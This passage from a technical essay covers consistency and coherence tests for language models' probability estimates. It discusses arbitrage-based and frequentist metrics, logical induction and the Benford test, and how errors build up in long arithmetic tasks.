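Earlier consistency tests mostly used linear measures, which depend only on how far the sum of the credences is from 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, and credences of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.10, so a linear measure scores the two pairs equally, with an arbitrage profit of 0.05 for each. Paleka and colleagues find this equal scoring counter-intuitive for many applications. Their measure gives the first pair a score of about 0.057, more than five times that of the second.

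Profits in a logarithmic market depend on ratios of prices as well as on their differences. If a model gives a claim 0.89 and its negation 0.01, its answers imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the claim is false. Insurance against that outcome would cost eleven times as much under the first answer as under the second. If the model instead gives 0.5 and 0.6, the implied chances are 50% and 60%. These are also 10 percentage points apart, but the insurance would cost only a fifth more under the second answer.

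The trader's profit in such a market also measures how far the prices are from coherence. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) prove in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* that, for a broad class of market makers, the largest guaranteed profit equals a divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones. For logarithmic markets it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Choosing between the two profits therefore means choosing how to measure distance between probabilities.

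The market version also handles conditional questions, for which the dealer cancels all trades if the condition turns out false. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to wind given rain, and 0.4 to both, where the product rule requires 0.3. The formula that Paleka and colleagues derive for this check gives 0.011, the same as if the model gave one claim 0.3 in one wording and 0.4 in another.

### Allowing for noise

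Paleka and colleagues also wanted a measure that tolerates random variation. An election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next is incoherent in the strict sense but may still be useful. Their *frequentist metric* compares the violation with the noise one would expect from a forecaster who simulates the world N times and reports how often each event occurs. An estimate of this kind has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. They assume that the errors on different questions are independent. For negation, the metric is

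|a + c − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + c(1 − c) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both credences are 0 or 1. A check fails if the metric exceeds 0.129, which is the 99% threshold for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations. Credences of 0.5 and 0.59, for example, just pass, with a metric of 0.128. The 400 sets how strict the test is and does not estimate the noise of any real model. Paleka and colleagues chose it to give the two metrics similar thresholds.

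The three measures give these values for a claim and its negation, including the refund example, in which the credences were 0.70 and 0.49:

| Credences | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.70 and 0.49 | 0.095 | 0.039 | 0.280 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The refund pair is the worst of the three by arbitrage profit, but the pair 0.89 and 0.01 is worse by the other two metrics. Two testers using different metrics could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, particularly if one model errs mostly on near-certain claims and another mostly on uncertain ones.

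The logarithmic metric's sensitivity near 0 and 1 has drawbacks. If the right credence in a claim is 99% and a model gives it 100% but correctly gives the negation 1%, the pair fails on the logarithmic metric, which is just over 0.01, but passes on the frequentist metric, which is 0.096. A model that gives 1 to both a claim and its negation has an arbitrage profit of 0.5, the most that a negation pair can have, but its logarithmic score is infinite. One such pair from a saturated readout would make an average over thousands of questions infinite, so a tester who uses the logarithmic metric has to keep credences slightly away from 0 and 1.

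### The cost of a complete check

Andrews points out that computing the arbitrage profit takes time polynomial in the number of events and atoms. This is fast if there are few atoms, and the number of atoms depends on how the questions are related. The ten claims about a digit of a product have ten atoms, however long the multiplied numbers are. If a tester asks about "A₁", "A₁ and A₂", "A₁, A₂ and A₃" and so on up to n claims, there are n + 1 atoms, since all that matters is how many of the claims hold before the first false one. But if the tester also asks about each Aᵢ separately, any combination of true and false is possible and the number of atoms is 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten claims and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

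Checking coherence without listing all the atoms is still an NP-complete problem, as Finger (2019) explains in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*. If k credences are coherent, some distribution that gives weight to at most k + 1 atoms produces them. A list of those atoms and their weights is a short proof of coherence, which a computer can check quickly. Finding such a list is at least as hard as the standard problem of deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, because assigning credence 1 to every formula is coherent exactly when they can.

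The problem remains NP-complete even when the questions are only about n basic claims and the conjunctions of pairs of them, as Itamar Pitowsky proved (cited in Abramsky, 2020, *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*). Fifty claims give 1,275 questions, which a tester could easily put to a language model.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and large sets can be manageable in practice. Finger describes column generation, which starts with a few atoms and uses a logic solver to find others that help reproduce the credences. Kroer and colleagues worked with bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, which had 2⁶³ possible outcomes and about 5,000 different tickets. They first enforced simple linear constraints, which remove part of the arbitrage with little computation, and then used integer programming to remove the rest. Once the tournament had advanced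 far enough for integer programming to run quickly, adding it gave more accurate prices than the simple constraints alone.

### Checks on a few claims at a time

A tester can also check for less than full coherence. Dragonevskiy considers a bounded trader who may combine bets on at most k claims. The trader's best profit is the largest arbitrage profit from any group of k or fewer claims, so it cannot fall as k increases. Pairs can reveal a violation of negation or a difference between two wordings, and groups of three can reveal violations involving a conjunction and its two parts. If the trader may bet on all the claims together, the best profit is the full arbitrage profit. Theories of coherence along infinite families instead restrict the trader's computing time.

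For any fixed group size k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A set of 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, and each group needs only a small linear program. This assumes the tester already knows which combinations of true and false are possible within each group, as when the tester builds the questions from a template. Finding out whether two complicated formulas can both be true may itself be a hard problem.

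Most of the mathematics here predates Dragonevskiy's work. Sherali and Adams described a hierarchy of progressively stricter approximations to problems of this kind in 1990, and Pitowsky studied the geometry of coherent credences around the same time. The only part Dragonevskiy claims as new is the link between levels of such a hierarchy and traders with limited portfolios.

A model can pass every coherence check on one or two statements at a time and still be badly incoherent. Let A, B and C be three claims, and say that two claims differ if exactly one of them is true. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to each of "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C". Every pair of these credences is coherent, because any two of the statements can be true or false in any combination. But all three statements cannot be true, because if A differs from B and B differs from C,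 then A and C are the same. Suppose a ticket on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the model buys tickets at prices equal to its credences. A bettor who sells the model a third of a ticket on each statement receives 0.9 and pays out at most two thirds, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.23. The nearest coherent credences are 2/3 each.

In *Logical Bell Inequalities*, Abramsky and Hardy (2012) prove the general rule behind this example. If N claims cannot all be true, their probabilities sum to at most N − 1. This is because at least one claim must be false, so the probabilities of falsehood sum to at least 1. More generally, as Abramsky explains, if at most K of the claims can be true together, their probabilities sum to at most K. If the sum is larger than K, selling equal stakes on all N claims guarantees a profit of (sum − K)/N.

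Abramsky and Hardy were interested in quantum physics, where measured probabilities break the rule. In a standard experiment, four statements that cannot all be true have probabilities of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which sum to 3.25, above the maximum of 3. Each probability comes from a different combination of measurements, and no experiment can make all the measurements at once. Abramsky describes such data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent", a description that also fits the three credences of 0.9.

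In an example from Finger, a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. The doctor's hypothesis gives a probability of 1 to each of three claims of the form "the patient has gene 1 or gene 2", and the data give 0.6 to each gene. Any five of these six probabilities are coherent, but the six together are not. The hypothesis requires an average of at least two genes per patient, but the data give 1.8. The arbitrage profit is 0.2/6, or about 0.033. A tester who examined every group of up to five claims would miss the incoherence. The ten consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues involve two to four questions each.

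Loops of "differs from" statements form a family of problems in which the incoherence gets smaller and harder to find as the loop grows. In each loop, an odd number n of yes-or-no claims are arranged in a circle, and each statement that two neighbours differ has a credence of 0.9. At most n − 1 of these statements can be true, but any credences in only n − 1 of them are coherent, so incoherence can be found only by checking all n together. The arbitrage profit is about 0.23 for three claims, 0.10 for five and 0.01 for nine, and the credences are coherent from eleven claims on.

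## Coherence along an endless family when computing time is limited

An indexed family has no largest member, so no linear program can check all of it at once. The obvious extension is to require coherence in the limit. As a reasoner gets more and more time to think about each claim, its credences must settle on values that a single probability distribution could have produced.

That still allows a reasoner to assign any credence to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation. In 2012 Abram Demski published a program that reaches coherent credences in the limit and must also, at stage n, assign probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. This requirement doesn't help much, because a claim about a computation too long to run may have no proof that short.

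Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed three ways to close this gap. All three test the reasoner on the nth claim of a family while its computing time is still limited, usually long before it could work out the answer.

### The Benford test

Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow it. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) apply it to a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and they doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit.

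Claim n of the family is "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". It is false for n = 1 and n = 2, and for larger n the only reasonable quick answer is a credence of about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its credence in claim n approaches log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n grows and its running time stays within a fixed bound.

The claims are not random, so the frequency alone does not make 0.301 the right credence. If the first digit turned out to be 1 whenever n was a multiple of 3, a reasoner should notice and use that. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define an *irreducible pattern* with probability p. Take any program W that quickly selects some of the claims, and let r be the fraction of true claims among the first m that it selects. The pattern is irreducible if, for some constant c that works for every W and every m of at least 3,

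|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

where k(W) is the length of W in bits. Long programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will select a lopsided group by luck. If a biased coin decided each claim, the condition would hold with probability 1. Nobody has proved it for the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, and the test assumes it.

A program that always answers 0.30103 passes the Benford test. The generalized version rules this out by requiring one program to find the right p for every irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes this version. For each claim, it looks for a simple class of claims that includes the claim, and for a probability that fits the class. A probability fits well if no short program can pick out members of the class whose known answers have a clearly different frequency. A language model trained on text about Benford's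 law could also pass the original test from memory, so a tester would need new functions whose frequencies appear nowhere in the model's training text.

The test concerns frequencies and guarantees coherence only in special cases. If the claims about each of the nine possible first digits form irreducible patterns, the nine credences approach log₁₀(1 + 1/d) for d = 1 to 9, and these values sum to 1. But if the digits are partly predictable, the test does not constrain the credences or their sum. The 2015 paper leaves open whether a program can pass the generalized test and also settle on coherent credences in every claim.

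### Inductive coherence

In the blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) proposed uniform coherence, a condition on relations between claims, and asked whether any program could meet it. The following year, in *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues revised the definition and gave a program that satisfies the revised version.

The definition applies to *quickly computable* sequences of sentences, which are those that some program can write out in order, reaching the nth sentence in time polynomial in n (at most a constant times a fixed power of n). Only writing the questions has to be fast, and answering them may take much longer. For example, "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" takes only a few symbols to write for any n. A script that fills in a question template with random numbers from a fixed seed also produces such a sequence.

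Let Mₙ(A) be the reasoner's credence in A at stage n, and let ⊥ be a contradiction. The reasoner is inductively coherent if:

1. Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0.
2. Mₙ(Aₙ) settles on some value whenever the sequence A₁, A₂, … is quickly computable and each claim provably implies the next.
3. Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, there is a proof that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true. The proof need not show which one.

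"This program stops within n steps" is an example of a sequence in which each claim implies the next.

These conditions force credences in equivalent claims together. Suppose Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent for every n, and both sequences are quickly computable. The negations of Aₙ are then quickly computable too, since the program only has to write "not" in front of each sentence. Exactly one of Aₙ, not-Aₙ and ⊥ is true, so by the third condition

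Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(not-Aₙ) + Mₙ(⊥) → 1

Because Bₙ is equivalent to Aₙ, exactly one of Bₙ, not-Aₙ and ⊥ is also true, so

Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(not-Aₙ) + Mₙ(⊥) → 1

Subtracting one line from the other gives Mₙ(Aₙ) − Mₙ(Bₙ) → 0. The two credences need not settle on a fixed value, but their difference must approach zero even if the length of the shortest proof that Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent grows faster than exponentially, so that the reasoner cannot find the proof by stage n.

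The condition on three claims also extends to larger sets. If exactly one of A, B, C and D is true, the credences in A, B and "C or D" must sum to 1 in the limit. The credences in C, D and "neither C nor D" must also sum to 1 in the limit, as must the credences in "C or D" and "neither C nor D". Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives M(A) + M(B) + M(C) + M(D) → 1. Repeating this step gives the check on the ten possible values of a digit.

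Some relations hold between questions of different sizes. For example, if claim n is "2n is the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes", for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, then at most one of the claims can be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credence in claim n at stage n must therefore approach 0 as n grows.

Their program samples random programs and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It discards a list if a search of limited length finds a contradiction with the axioms or with the lists it has already accepted. The credence in a sentence at stage n is the probability that the sentence ends up among the accepted claims. Each run uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits, so an exact calculation at stage 3 would already have to cover 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. The program proves that inductive coherence is possible, but it isn't practical.

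Inductive coherence does not require credences to match frequencies. A reasoner could give 0.91 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7 and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits, and these credences would pass the sum check. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a claim should get a credence of about 10%, but that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to arrive at that value.

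### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) obtains both properties from a single condition about betting. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow source of proofs, called a deductive process, adds theorems to a public list each day. A *trader* is a program that takes n and computes, in time polynomial in n, what to buy and sell at that day's prices.

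Whether a trader is winning depends on the value of its holdings under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems listed so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that the trader risks a fixed amount and can gain without end. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

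For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem goes onto the list on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. Every share is worth $1, so the trader is $500 ahead after a thousand days and keeps gaining. A reasoner that makes the same mistake only until day 10 loses $5 and can still meet the criterion. In this respect the criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, which rules out any set of credences that allows even a single sure loss.

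A trader's order sizes must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" would have no workable price. Traders would buy if the price were below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were 50 cents or more, because the sentence would be false.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day, their algorithm adds one trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limits each trader's losses, and merges the traders' orders into those of a single combined trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, so no trader on the list can exploit them.

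The criterion has three main consequences for families of questions.

If a quickly computable sequence consists entirely of theorems, the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For any particular n, running the program proves that its output is one of the three. If this takes 10ⁿ days, the proof for n = 6 arrives after a million days. But by some finite day the inductor has learned the pattern, and from then on it is nearly certain of the nth case on day n. If its credence in new cases kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could buy one share for under 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. The trader would never have more than $1 at risk, and its profits would have no limit.

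If, for every n, exactly one of k claims is true, the sum of their credences on day n approaches 1. If exactly three of seven are true, the sum approaches 3, even while the individual credences change with evidence. The theorem covers any linear equation or inequality that a program can write out in polynomial time, as long as the absolute values of its coefficients add up to less than a fixed limit for all n.

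The limit on coefficients matters for families whose relations involve more and more claims. The credence in a conjunction of n claims must be at least the sum of the n separate credences minus (n − 1). The coefficients in this inequality add up to 2n, so it must be divided by 2n before the theorem applies. Credences can violate the original inequality by at most 1, so they can violate the divided one by at most 1/(2n), which shrinks to 0 as n grows, whatever the credences are. The theorem therefore places no constraint on this relation. It does constrain neighbouring members of the family, because the rule that a conjunction of n + 1 claims is no more probable than the conjunction of the first n involves only two credences.

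Suppose a sequence of claims is true with frequency p, and no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, selects a group of them with a different frequency. Then the inductor's credence in claim n on day n approaches p. For example, if the digits of π too far out for anyone to compute are that hard to predict, the inductor's credence that one of them is a 7 approaches 10%.

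Correct credences can still look badly calibrated if the claims are not independent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the claims in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right credence in each claim is 0.5, yet every claim in a block of a billion might be true. The same can happen on a smaller scale when testing a language model, if many questions depend on one hidden fact.

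A logical inductor is also inductively coherent, but its credences in instances only partly constrain its credences in general claims. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction doesn't connect "x has property P" with "some number has property P". This is somewhat too strong, since any instance implies the existence claim and the credences must come to respect that implication. But the credence in the existence claim need not equal the limit of the credences in "one of the first n numbers has property P" as n grows. According to a comment on Garrabrant's 2015 post, a reasoner can similarly become nearly certain of every instance of a universal claim and remain unsure of the claim itself. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can avoid this in every case. A tester can count a model as incoherent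 if it gives a rule a higher credence than one of its instances, but not if it gives 0.99 to each instance and 0.8 to the rule.

### Why the bettor's computing time must be limited too

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bettor can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bettor who has multiplied two numbers can do this to any model that is unsure of a digit in their product. If the bettor has unlimited time, a model is therefore safe from a Dutch book if and only if all its answers are correct, so no uncertain model can be coherent.

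When traders are limited to polynomial time, lasting uncertainty is acceptable only about answers they can't work out, such as the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 or the output of a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has no shortcut. Schoolbook multiplication takes polynomial time, so a trader can work out the product, buy the right digit and repeat this at every size. A logical inductor must therefore eventually give the right digit a credence close to 1. Giving each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1 at every size would pass the sum check but fail the logical induction criterion.

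A tester who wants to treat a credence of 0.1 as reasonable for a hard multiplication needs a weaker bettor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works just as well with traders limited to linear time, although the resulting inductor has fewer desirable properties. A linear-time bettor can read two n-digit numbers and add up ten prices, but doesn't have time to carry out n² single-digit multiplications. Dragonevskiy limits the number of claims in a bet and also fixes in advance the inference rules that determine which combinations of answers count as possible. The limit alone would not be enough, since a bettor who knows the product needs to bet on only one claim.

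The reasoner in these theories also gets far more computing time than any single bettor. A logical inductor's algorithm has to simulate a growing crowd of traders and search for prices that defeat all of them together, and *Logical Induction* calls the running time abysmal. In *Inductive Coherence*, a single stage may take exponential time or longer. The theorems therefore show that a slow reasoner can keep fast bettors from exploiting it, but not that a language model can do the same against a bettor with as much computing time as the model has.

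### What could play the part of n for a language model

In the theories, n is the question's number and also determines how long the reasoner has worked. The inductor reaches claim 50 on day 50, with more computing power and more listed theorems than it had on day 49. A language model's weights, however, stay fixed after training. If the model has to answer immediately, it uses the same number of layers to multiply hundred-digit numbers as three-digit ones, and the extra work comes only from the longer prompt.

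The closest substitute for a later day is a longer written chain of reasoning, because each additional token requires another pass through the model. A tester could allow 100n tokens for size n, or 10n². In the theory, the choice between two polynomial schedules makes little difference. If a sequence is quickly computable, the sequence of its even-numbered members is too, so an inductor that learns the pattern at one claim a day must eventually learn it at two a day, or at n² claims by day n. In an experiment, the choice could decide the result. At n = 100 the two schedules allow 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Schoolbook multiplication of two 100-digit numbers requires 10,000 single-digit products before any addition, and a model with the smaller budget could hardly write them all down.

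More reasoning may not improve a model's coherence the way a later day does in the theory. *Latent Coherence* tested whether seven frontier models obeyed the law of total probability, under which the probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely the cases are. The persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and unrelated to the length of the reasoning. This result doesn't show what would happen if a tester raised the budget along with n, because the models reasoned for however long they happened to, and the questions did not form a family of growing size. Still, it gives testers a reason to record how many tokens a model uses and to measure the effect of the budget instead of assuming it.

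If the budget stays fixed while n grows, the theorems no longer predict any improvement. Eventually the work exceeds the budget, and the model can keep its credences coherent only on relations that are no harder to respect at large sizes, such as "Exactly one of these ten digits is correct." The equivalence of two long expressions may become too hard to respect if the model has to simplify both to notice it. A logical inductor may make bad mistakes early in a family and improve later, whereas a model with a fixed budget should do best on the small cases.

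A model also has a maximum prompt length, so it can never receive most members of an endless family. A claim about its behavior in the limit is therefore a claim about a procedure, such as "use this model with a context window and a reasoning budget that grow with n". Successive models from one developer could serve as the days instead, since each is usually trained with more computation than the last. But there are only a few such models, and their training methods change along with the amount of computation.

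The theories also give the reasoner feedback. As the deductive process lists more theorems, traders that were right about earlier claims gain influence over the inductor's prices. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from question n to question n + 1 unless the tester puts the earlier answers in the prompt. Solved examples of smaller sizes would roughly correspond to the list of theorems. Without them, a test measures the patterns the model learned in training, not how quickly it picks up a new one.

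The restriction to mathematical sentences is easier to relax. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic claims could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the deductive process supplying each image as it arrives. A family of forecasts over n days fits the framework in the same way if someone reports the outcomes.

### What a finite test can measure

No finite set of answers can refute a claim about a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on day 23 were changed to 0. A finite test also cannot confirm that a reasoner is a logical inductor, because a reasoner with perfect credences for the first million problem sizes may fail at every larger size.

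The theory doesn't give a deadline by which a good reasoner should have improved. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 0.05, and compute a day after which a certain logical inductor's credence would stay above 0.95 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the inductor's credence after the computed days for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the inductor's credence settles below 1, so for some margin it will be too low after the deadline, which shows that no proof exists. No program can tell theorems from non-theorems in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no program can compute these deadlines. This rules out a general formula, but someone might still be able to work out a deadline for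 a particular family.

A claim about a limit becomes testable once it gives a specific threshold and problem size. "The violations approach 0" means that for every threshold ε there is some size N beyond which all violations are smaller than ε. Since the claim doesn't specify N, no test result can contradict it. A single reproducible failure at 30 digits would, however, refute the claim that "from 20 digits on, the ten credences sum to within 0.05 of 1."

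A tester can also estimate N over the range of sizes tested. Suppose the sum of the ten credences is off by 0.20 at 2 digits, 0.12 at 4, 0.06 at 8, 0.04 at 16 and 0.03 at 32. With a threshold of 0.05, the violations fall below the threshold at 16 digits and stay there up to 32. If the violations grow with n instead, as one would expect with a fixed budget, the useful figure is the largest size before they pass the threshold. Either figure depends on the threshold and the spacing of the sizes, so the tester should choose the threshold and spacing before seeing the answers. The number of questions matters too. If none of 100 randomly chosen questions of a given size produces a violation above the threshold, the true rate of such violations could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

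The theorems mostly concern the nth question on the nth day. A tester can vary question size and computing time separately by asking questions of each size with several reasoning budgets, then finding the smallest budget that brings violations below the threshold at each size. If the required budget grows in proportion to n, this suggests that the model is applying a pattern that takes little computation. If it grows as fast as the computation needed to find the answer, the model may be coherent only because it has solved the problem. If no budget is large enough at some size, more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to help at larger sizes.

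Exploitation can also be tested over a finite range of sizes. The tester writes the bettor's program before the test, states how much computing time it may use, and adds up its guaranteed profit over all the sizes tested. For example, the bettor could sell one ticket on each of the ten digits whenever the ten prices total more than $1. If the total is $1.10 at each of 50 sizes, the bettor makes $5, and the profit keeps growing for as long as the violations continue. If the excess starts at 10 cents and halves at each size, the bettor's total profit never exceeds 20 cents. A steadily growing profit shows that the model has not corrected the pattern this bettor exploits within the range tested, but a profit that levels off does not prove that the model will stay coherent at larger sizes.

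## Arithmetic facts of increasing length

A model can respect many relations between multiplication questions without finding the product. Other expected relations, in particular that confidence falls as the numbers get longer, look like rules of probability but aren't. A tester who treats them as rules will count ordinary mistakes as incoherence.

### Relations that hold at every length

Suppose a model is asked in separate questions about three candidate answers to 47 × 83, and gives credences of 0.80 to 3901, which is correct, 0.15 to 3891 and 0.15 to 3911. At most one candidate can be right, so coherent credences would sum to at most 1, but these sum to 1.10. A bettor can exploit this by selling the model a third of a $1 ticket on each candidate, at prices equal to its credences. The bettor collects about $0.367 and pays out at most $0.333, so the arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar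 use is a guaranteed 0.033 per unit staked.

Swapping the factors doesn't change the product, so "47 × 83 = 3901" and "83 × 47 = 3901" must get the same credence. If a model gives them 0.80 and 0.60, a bettor can buy half a ticket on the second at 0.60, sell half a ticket on the first at 0.80, and make 0.10. Other equivalences connect different members of the family. The product of 47 and 83 is 3901 exactly when 470 × 83 is 39,010, and exactly when 47 × 84 is 3901 + 47, or 3948.

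The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the product of 47 and 83 ends in 1, and a candidate answer such as 3902 must get a credence of 0. This check takes one single-digit multiplication whether the factors have two digits or two hundred.

A slightly longer check is casting out nines, which uses the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. Both 47 and 83 leave 2, so their product must leave 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of 3901 sum to 13, which also leaves 4. The digits of the candidate answers 3891 and 3911 sum to 21 and 14, which leave 3 and 5, so both candidates must get credence 0. The work grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

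If the product exceeds 3950 it also exceeds 3900, so the credence that it exceeds a threshold must never rise as the threshold rises. These credences must also agree with the credences in individual candidates, so the credence in "more than 3900" minus the credence in "more than 3901" must equal the credence in 3901.

The arbitrage profit depends on which of these relations the tester enforces. If the tester enforces only the rule that at most one candidate can be correct, the credences of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.15 allow a profit of 0.033. A bettor who can cast out nines knows that tickets on 3891 can't pay out, and makes 0.15 per unit staked by selling them. A bettor who has done the multiplication buys 3901 at 0.80 and makes 0.20.

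Quick checks such as comparing the last digit and casting out nines are not enough to identify the correct product of two long numbers. About one wrong answer in 90 passes both checks, which leaves about 10¹⁸ possible answers for two ten-digit factors.

### Why confidence need not fall with length

No axiom of probability requires a model to be less confident about a ten-digit multiplication than about a two-digit one. The two claims concern different products, and a tester who hasn't worked them out knows of no relation between them. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty, since 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 is easier than 47 × 83. If a model gives 0.7 to its answers on short products and 0.9 to its answers on long ones, but is right less often on the long ones, it is badly calibrated but hasn't violated any relation between the questions.

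The usual argument for falling confidence is that errors compound. If each step of a calculation is right with probability 0.99, ten steps are all right with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and a hundred with 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. This holds if errors are independent or, more generally by the product rule, if 0.99 is the probability of each step given that every earlier step was right. But if 0.99 is only the overall probability of each step, coherence allows anything from 0.90 to 0.99 for ten steps and anything from 0 to 0.99 for a hundred. For example, a model that misreads the question once in a hundred times, gets every step wrong when it does, and otherwise makes no mistakes would have a 0.99 chance of success at every length.

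"The first hundred steps are all right" implies "the first ten steps are all right", so a model cannot coherently give the first claim a higher credence than the second. But this constraint applies to two stages of one calculation, rather than to problems of different lengths. It also doesn't limit the credence that the final product is right, because a model can correct an early slip and still reach the right product.

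In an early attempt to train calibrated confidence in arithmetic, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) grouped problems by operation, number format and number of digits, and trained GPT-3 to state its success rate on each group as its confidence. This treats all problems in a group as equally difficult. As the paper points out, it could therefore attach low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. After training on addition and subtraction, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.155 on multiplication and division, about the same as the 0.153 from always stating one fixed number. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence did much better than the fixed number (0.220 against 0.341).

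### How errors build up

Experiments on long calculations give different answers about compounding, depending on the task and on how the model works through it.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now at least a generation old. Every model without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy on long numbers, but accuracy didn't fall steadily with length. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. A calibrated GPT-5 would therefore have been more confident in its answers at 75 digits than at 74.

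Many of the mistakes were at *close carries*, columns where the digits sum to 9 or 10 and a small slip can change whether to carry. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and assumed that models err at each one independently with probability p. They set p to match the overall error rate, so they tested the assumption by predicting where the first error would fall. The predictions were often close, especially for the open model Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than expected at the final close carry. Independence is a fair approximation here, but the n in (1 − p)ⁿ is the number of close carries, which occur in about a fifth of columns.

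In other tasks, the error rate per step rises as the task goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned integers to common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its integer to a running total. If errors were independent, a model with accuracy p per step would have a one-half chance of a perfect record after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes by turn 15.

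To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers in the history, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 numbers from a single prompt with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, this would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps.

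Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. They kept the error rate per move nearly constant as they added disks by using a fresh conversation for each move, containing the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They then sampled each move until one answer was three votes ahead, and GPT-4.1-mini finished the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

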